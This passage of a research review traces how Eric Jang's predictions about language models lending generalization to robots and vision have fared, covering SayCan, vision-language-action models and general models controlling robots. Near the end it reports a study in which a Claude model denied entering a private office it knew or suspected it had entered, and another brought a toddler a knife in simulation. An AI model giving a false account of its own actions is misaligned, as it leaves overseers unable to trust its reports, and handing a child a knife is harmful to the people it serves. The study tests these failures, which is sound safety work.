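where z_video and z_text are the two embeddings, scaled to length 1. The second term is zero when they point in the same direction. They applied the same term to videos of the robot's own demonstrations. The embeddings then grouped tasks more by meaning, and for new videos of the training tasks, the closest of the 100 commands was the right one 84% of the time in one version of the encoder.

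Jang reports that his team had "struggled for years" to get held-out tasks working from human videos, and succeeded only after aligning the videos to language. This fits the bolt-on idea, in which language organizes data of another kind. But the effect on the robot was small. Success averaged 19% on the four held-out tasks that used a single set of objects, and only about 2% on the 24 that mixed objects from two sets. So the alignment did little for the new combinations that matter most to Jang's argument.

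### The prediction about computer vision

Jang also predicted, with 70% confidence, that within five years, by 17 December 2026, a model would use knowledge from "internet-scale natural language datasets" to set a record on a vision benchmark that doesn't involve natural language, such as ImageNet, where models sort photos into 1,000 categories. He said the model could train on language datasets directly or reuse an existing language model.

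The first result that might fulfil the prediction came within five months. In *CoCa*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported 91.0% on ImageNet, just above the previous best of 90.9%. They trained the model to match images with texts and to write captions. Half of each training batch consisted of web images with their descriptions, and the other half of labelled images with the labels turned into phrases like "a photo of the cat, animal". They trained CoCa from scratch, without a text-only dataset or an existing language model, so it meets the prediction only on a loose reading that counts image captions as natural language data.

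*OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, November 2023) arguably meets the strict reading. It is a single network trained on images, video, audio, depth maps, 3D scans and the text of English Wikipedia, with a separate encoder for each type of data and a shared transformer in the middle. After further training on ImageNet, it reached 92.4%, against a previous best of 91.1%. Wikipedia is a language dataset, but it is tiny next to the web text that language models learn from, so someone could fairly object that it isn't "internet-scale".

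So the prediction came true early on the loose reading, and probably on the strict one too. Jang predicted only that such a model would appear, so it doesn't matter who has held the record since.

It is much less clear that text was responsible for either record. In a smaller test by Yu and colleagues on labelled images alone, predicting the labels as text scored 84.9% after fine-tuning, and predicting them as ordinary categories scored 85.1%. Srivastava and Sharma showed that enlarging the image encoder alone gave only 89.1%, so training on many kinds of data probably helped. But they did not report a version without Wikipedia, and the video or depth data could account for the gain. Their paper is also careless in places. For example, it gives the network's accuracy on a scene-recognition benchmark as 63.5% in a table and 61.6% in the text.

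### Language-model layers inside vision models

A more direct test is to put part of a language model into a vision model. In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) took one layer block from LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and attached it to the end of an image classifier. They kept the block's weights frozen, added a small trainable layer on each side to make the sizes fit, and trained the rest of the classifier from scratch. The classifier had no text as input or output.

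Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on the size of the classifier. The largest classifier's accuracy also rose from 23.4% to 26.9% on a set of natural photos chosen to fool such models. Accuracy on these photos is closer to a test of generalization than ordinary ImageNet accuracy is.

The researchers checked whether the extra layers alone explained the gain. The middle-sized classifier scored 80.1% without the block and 80.7% with it. Adding only the small trainable layers gave 80.4%, half the gain. A randomly initialized block of the same size gave 76.9%, but Pang and colleagues trained that block along with the classifier, so its poor score may reflect the difficulty of training something so large on ImageNet. A random block that stayed frozen would have been a fairer control.

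Training the LLaMA block instead of freezing it lowered the score to 78.9% because the model overfitted. This seems to contradict what Rothermel and colleagues found, but here the rest of the network could adapt to images, and only one block came from the language model instead of nearly the whole network.

Other results fit Jang's hope that better language models would lend more generalization. In shorter training runs with blocks from OPT, another family of language models, the two smallest models lowered accuracy from about 75% to below 72%, while the three larger ones raised it, up to 76.3% for the largest. But larger models also have larger blocks, so it's hard to say how much of this comes from better language ability. Pang and colleagues think the frozen block acts as a filter that amplifies the informative parts of an image. That would be useful, but Jang had in mind a different ability,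 recombining concepts.

### Which text helps with vision

In the largest study of the question, *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) examined what kind of text a language model should be trained on before it learns to use images. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments, training language models on different mixtures of text and then connecting each to an image encoder through a small network that turns image features into tokens for the language model. This design is similar to Jang's sketch, and Han and colleagues describe designs of this type as the most widely used. They first trained the connection with the language model frozen, then trained further on images paired with instructions, and tested the result on 16 sets of questions about images.

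Text describing how things look helped, but only a little was needed. Text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept improving the results until it made up about 75% of the mixture. When the researchers varied both, the best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The benefit for reasoning questions was nearly the same with three different image encoders, which suggests it came from the language model. Perception, such as reading a chart or noticing a small object, depended more on the image encoder and on training with images.

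This is probably the best support for Jang's transfer claim outside robotics. If text helped only by supplying facts about the visible world, descriptions of that world should have been the most valuable part. They weren't, so something more abstract seems to transfer. The strong results from code and mathematics are a little awkward for Jang, though, because he preferred natural language to formal systems for its vagueness.

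One limit of the study is that its tests consist of questions in words, so a better language model may simply be better at answering questions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that models can sometimes "hack" visual tasks by using language alone. The reasoning was also poor overall. When models were asked to explain their answers, another model judged 4.5% of the explanations to be sound when none of the text was code, and 9.5% when all of it was.

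Transfer can also run from images to language. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) reports that models trained on images of documents, using a quarter of the token budget, did better on scientific reasoning than models trained on text from the same documents. The documents contain plenty of writing, so the image-trained models were still learning from language, but they also had the visual information that plain text leaves out.

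## SayCan and the robots built on language models since

In April 2022, four months after the essay, Jang and his colleagues at Google released SayCan, a system in which a language model decides what a kitchen robot should do next. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) starts from a problem with simply asking a language model for a plan. If you tell the model you have spilled a drink, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot doesn't have one and couldn't operate it.

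### How SayCan chooses a step

SayCan gives the language model a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". At every step it computes two numbers for each skill. The language model supplies p(skill | instruction), the probability that this description comes next in a plan for the instruction. An affordance function supplies p(success | situation, skill), the estimated probability that the skill will succeed in the robot's present situation. The robot runs the skill with the highest product:

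p(success | situation, skill) × p(skill | instruction)

SayCan then adds that skill's description to the prompt and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest. Multiplying the two probabilities makes sense if a skill that fails contributes nothing, because the chance of progress is then the chance that the skill is the right one times the chance that it works.

Suppose you have spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge. With invented numbers, the first step might look like this:

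| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If the robot used only the language model's scores, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying those scores by the affordances makes it look for a sponge first. Once it has found one, the affordance of "pick up the sponge" might rise to 0.85, and the robot would choose that skill next.

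The affordances came from reinforcement learning in a simulator. A successful attempt earned a reward of 1 and a failed one 0, so a skill's expected reward is its probability of success. Some of the robot's movements came from imitation learning with the BC-Z method.

### 101 instructions in two kitchens

The researchers tested SayCan in a real office kitchen and in a mock one, where the robot had learned its skills. SayCan used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The instructions ranged from "Let go of the coke can" to requests that took ten or more steps. Three people judged each plan and each performance, and at least two had to approve for it to count as a success.

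| Setup | Planned correctly | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan with PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan with PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| SayCan with FLAN, an earlier language model | 70% | 61% |
| PaLM without affordances | 67% | not measured |
| Policy given the raw instruction | no plan | 0% |
| Policy given the nearest known command | no plan | 9% |

Affordances mattered most when the right step depended on what the robot had already done. On these instructions, SayCan planned correctly 64% of the time, compared with 18% without affordances. Long tasks often failed because the language model selected "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects. Stopping early in this way is a failure of productivity, one of the five kinds of generalization in Jang's essay.

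The 0% result casts some doubt on Jang's remark that the language model did the "heavy lifting" in BC-Z. As in BC-Z, the policy in this test received its instructions through a frozen sentence encoder, yet it failed every request, even those for a single skill. When the researchers used the same encoder to replace each request with the most similar known command, the robot carried out 60% of the single-skill requests but none of the longer ones. So the encoder often placed a reworded request close to the right command, but the policy couldn't use that similarity.

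Replacing FLAN with PaLM raised the execution success rate from 61% to 74%. This excited Ahn and colleagues because it suggested that robots would improve as language models did. Nearly all of the gain came from better planning, since the robot carried out about 88% of the correct plans with PaLM and 87% with FLAN. Why PaLM planned better is unclear, because the two models differed in both size and training data. In a separate test of planning without execution, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did almost as well as the one with 540 billion.

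When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them, and a better planner could not have prevented those failures.

SayCan also struggled with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", a weakness it inherited from the language model. Jang's essay had used negation to show what natural language adds to a toy grammar. SayCan did better when the model wrote a short explanation before scoring the skills. Asked for a fruit-flavored drink without caffeine, the model first restated the request and wrote that it would bring the lime soda, then planned the steps. Ahn and colleagues give a few successful examples, which don't show how often this works.

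### What the essay anticipated

Jang had predicted that improvements in language models would bring better generalization in other domains. SayCan supports this prediction for planning, but its design differs from the one he described. Its language model arranges skills that other networks have learned, without receiving images or controlling movements. It can therefore produce new sequences of skills, but the movements in each skill generalize only as far as that skill's training allows.

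Vision-language-action models, in which a single network turns images and an instruction into movements, are much closer to Jang's bolt-on design. The first was Google's RT-2, which This Week in Robotic Learning's *A guide to VLAs* dates to July 2023. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) explains that Google's researchers took a language model that could already process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. In one demonstration of RT-2, the robot picked up a banana and moved it to the number 3.

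Unlike in the bolt-on design, RT-2's developers kept training the language model instead of freezing it. That fits what Rothermel and colleagues found with GPT-2. RT-2 was slow. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second.

### Where vision-language-action models stop generalizing

If these models inherited a language model's ability to generalize, rewording an instruction shouldn't affect their performance much, and they should often be able to do new tasks with familiar objects. The evidence on both points is discouraging.

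One test used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects and rephrases instructions. It compared π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, with an agent that controls the robot by writing code. According to Daily AI News, the two did about equally well when the objects moved, but the agent was much more robust to rephrasing. The researchers say this is because the agent interprets the instruction directly and doesn't depend on a particular set of training examples. π0.5's sensitivity to rephrasing is a failure of substitutivity in a system built on a language model, where Jang would least expect one.

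The best evidence on new tasks comes from *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic. The researchers tested MolmoAct, another vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. MolmoAct did well on these. It couldn't complete any of the three new tasks that the researchers made up in scenes from the same benchmark. Three tasks are very few, but systematicity should have helped with this kind of change.

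*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) draws the same general conclusion, that robot training data limits how well these models handle unseen tasks and environments, and gives this as a reason to try general models instead. Perhaps training on a narrow set of robot demonstrations causes a model to stop using much of what it learned from text, though these results don't establish that.

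Berman and colleagues also tried putting a general model in charge of MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the general model could accept, adjust or replace it. On the familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the general models interfered with movements that would have worked. On the three new tasks, several combinations did better than MolmoAct, and the one with Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. This may be the clearest case of a language model helping a robot generalize beyond its training.

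### General models that control robots directly

Until recently, general models did very badly at controlling robots without a trained robot policy to carry out their commands. When Berman and colleagues had the models command the gripper directly, the best completed 5.5% of the LIBERO tasks and several completed none, even though the simulator paused while they computed each move.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. Jang points out that it was the same model millions of people were using for other things, not a specialized robot model. When Robocurve, a company that tests general models on robots, had it put a red block in a bowl, it succeeded 19 times out of 20. It fit a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Williams reports that it briefly ranked above π0.5 and other specialized models on RoboDojo,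 a robot benchmark.

These results also make SayCan's design look dated. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler test when it chose from a list of ready-made motions by their descriptions, roughly as SayCan's language model did. On the harder test, it controlled the movements itself, using the cameras, and succeeded 90% of the time. Each attempt cost about $5.

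Progress since then has been fast. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a benchmark of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later, according to iFeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November, general language models held the top two places in an index of robot policies, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

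Playground notes that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. On Robots' Last Exam, a new test of workplace jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

Part of the problem is that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which Williams considers far too slow for most robot tasks. Physical control is another part. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model beat existing methods by wide margins overall, but did worse when it had to set the angles of the robot's joints than when it specified where the gripper should go. *VICTR* (2026), which reports a small pilot study, is less favorable. It concludes that GPT-6 Astra plans well but that specialized policies still carry out the movements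 better. The disagreement may come from the choice of tasks, since success varies so much between tasks.

### How much of this comes from language?

The jump from 19.6% to 41.2% is strong practical support for Jang's prediction, because OpenAI improved a general model and the robots it controlled got better. But models like GPT-6 Astra learn from much more than text, so their success doesn't show that the structure of language was responsible.

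Berman and colleagues have some evidence on this from slightly older models. They replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, apparently because they were poor at getting precise spatial information from images. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were getting useful information from the images that the descriptions left out. Giving the models more room to reason in words made little difference to most results. The researchers attribute the improvement between generations to other things, such as better vision and 3D understanding. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when they gave it a simple tool for moving a marker over the image and looking up the object and distance at that spot.

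Good conduct in text doesn't reliably carry over to robots either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Some failures involved more than poor perception. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these aren't real-world rates, but the results suggest that a model can give the right answer in writing and still not act on it.

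### Jang's changing bets

Jang has moved away from text as the source of a robot's generalization. In *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper*, published in June, Jang (2023) reviewed a Google DeepMind model that learned to control several kinds of robot arm. He still called language processing the field "at the forefront of generalization", but the idea he took from it was to turn every input and output into tokens and use the same transformer architecture. That is a weaker claim than saying a trained language model's knowledge will transfer.

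He also asked whether models trained on internet data, such as GPT-4 with images, would eventually control robots with no robot training. If so, he wrote, roboticists should stop wasting their time on real robots. The RoboCat results suggested otherwise. DeepMind's researchers had fine-tuned 59 vision models trained on internet-scale data and chosen the best two, both trained to match images with text, for further tests. These did reasonably well in simulation, but Jang called them "pretty terrible in real" compared with a model trained on robot data. He concluded that data from real robots would stay valuable for the foreseeable future.

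In the same post, Jang gives a reason to be careful with robot success rates. In one RoboCat experiment, fixing a board to the center of the workspace raised the success rate from 38% to 64%. He suspects that hundreds of such choices go into every robot experiment, and that many of them matter more than the methods being compared.

When Jang left 1X in January 2026, he described his career as a series of bets on "magical objects", meaning techniques that generalize better than anyone would expect. In *leaving 1x*, Jang (2026) says he bet with BC-Z on supervised learning's ability to absorb data, and on "just ask for generalization". He doesn't mention language models as part of that bet, though he lists generalization to unseen commands among BC-Z's contributions. At 1X he bet on video models, because their training data is fairly similar to what a robot needs to learn.

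By September 2026, Jang had a general recipe: get broad generalization from one kind of data, then use a small amount of robot data to teach control. This is quite close to the bolt-on idea, except that the broad data is no longer text. It began as recordings of other robots, and then came to include recordings from handheld grippers and video filmed from a person's point of view. Jang gives rough amounts for 2026:

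- millions of hours of first-person video
- hundreds of thousands of hours of handheld gripper data
- tens of thousands of hours of people steering robots remotely
- a few hours of high-quality demonstrations on the particular robot

That changes the dishwashing question again. Most of the kitchens in the training data could be ones where a person, not a robot, washed the dishes. But Jang also wrote in the same post that language models could now perform robot tasks zero-shot. He had raised that possibility in 2023, and the RoboCat results had seemed to count against it.
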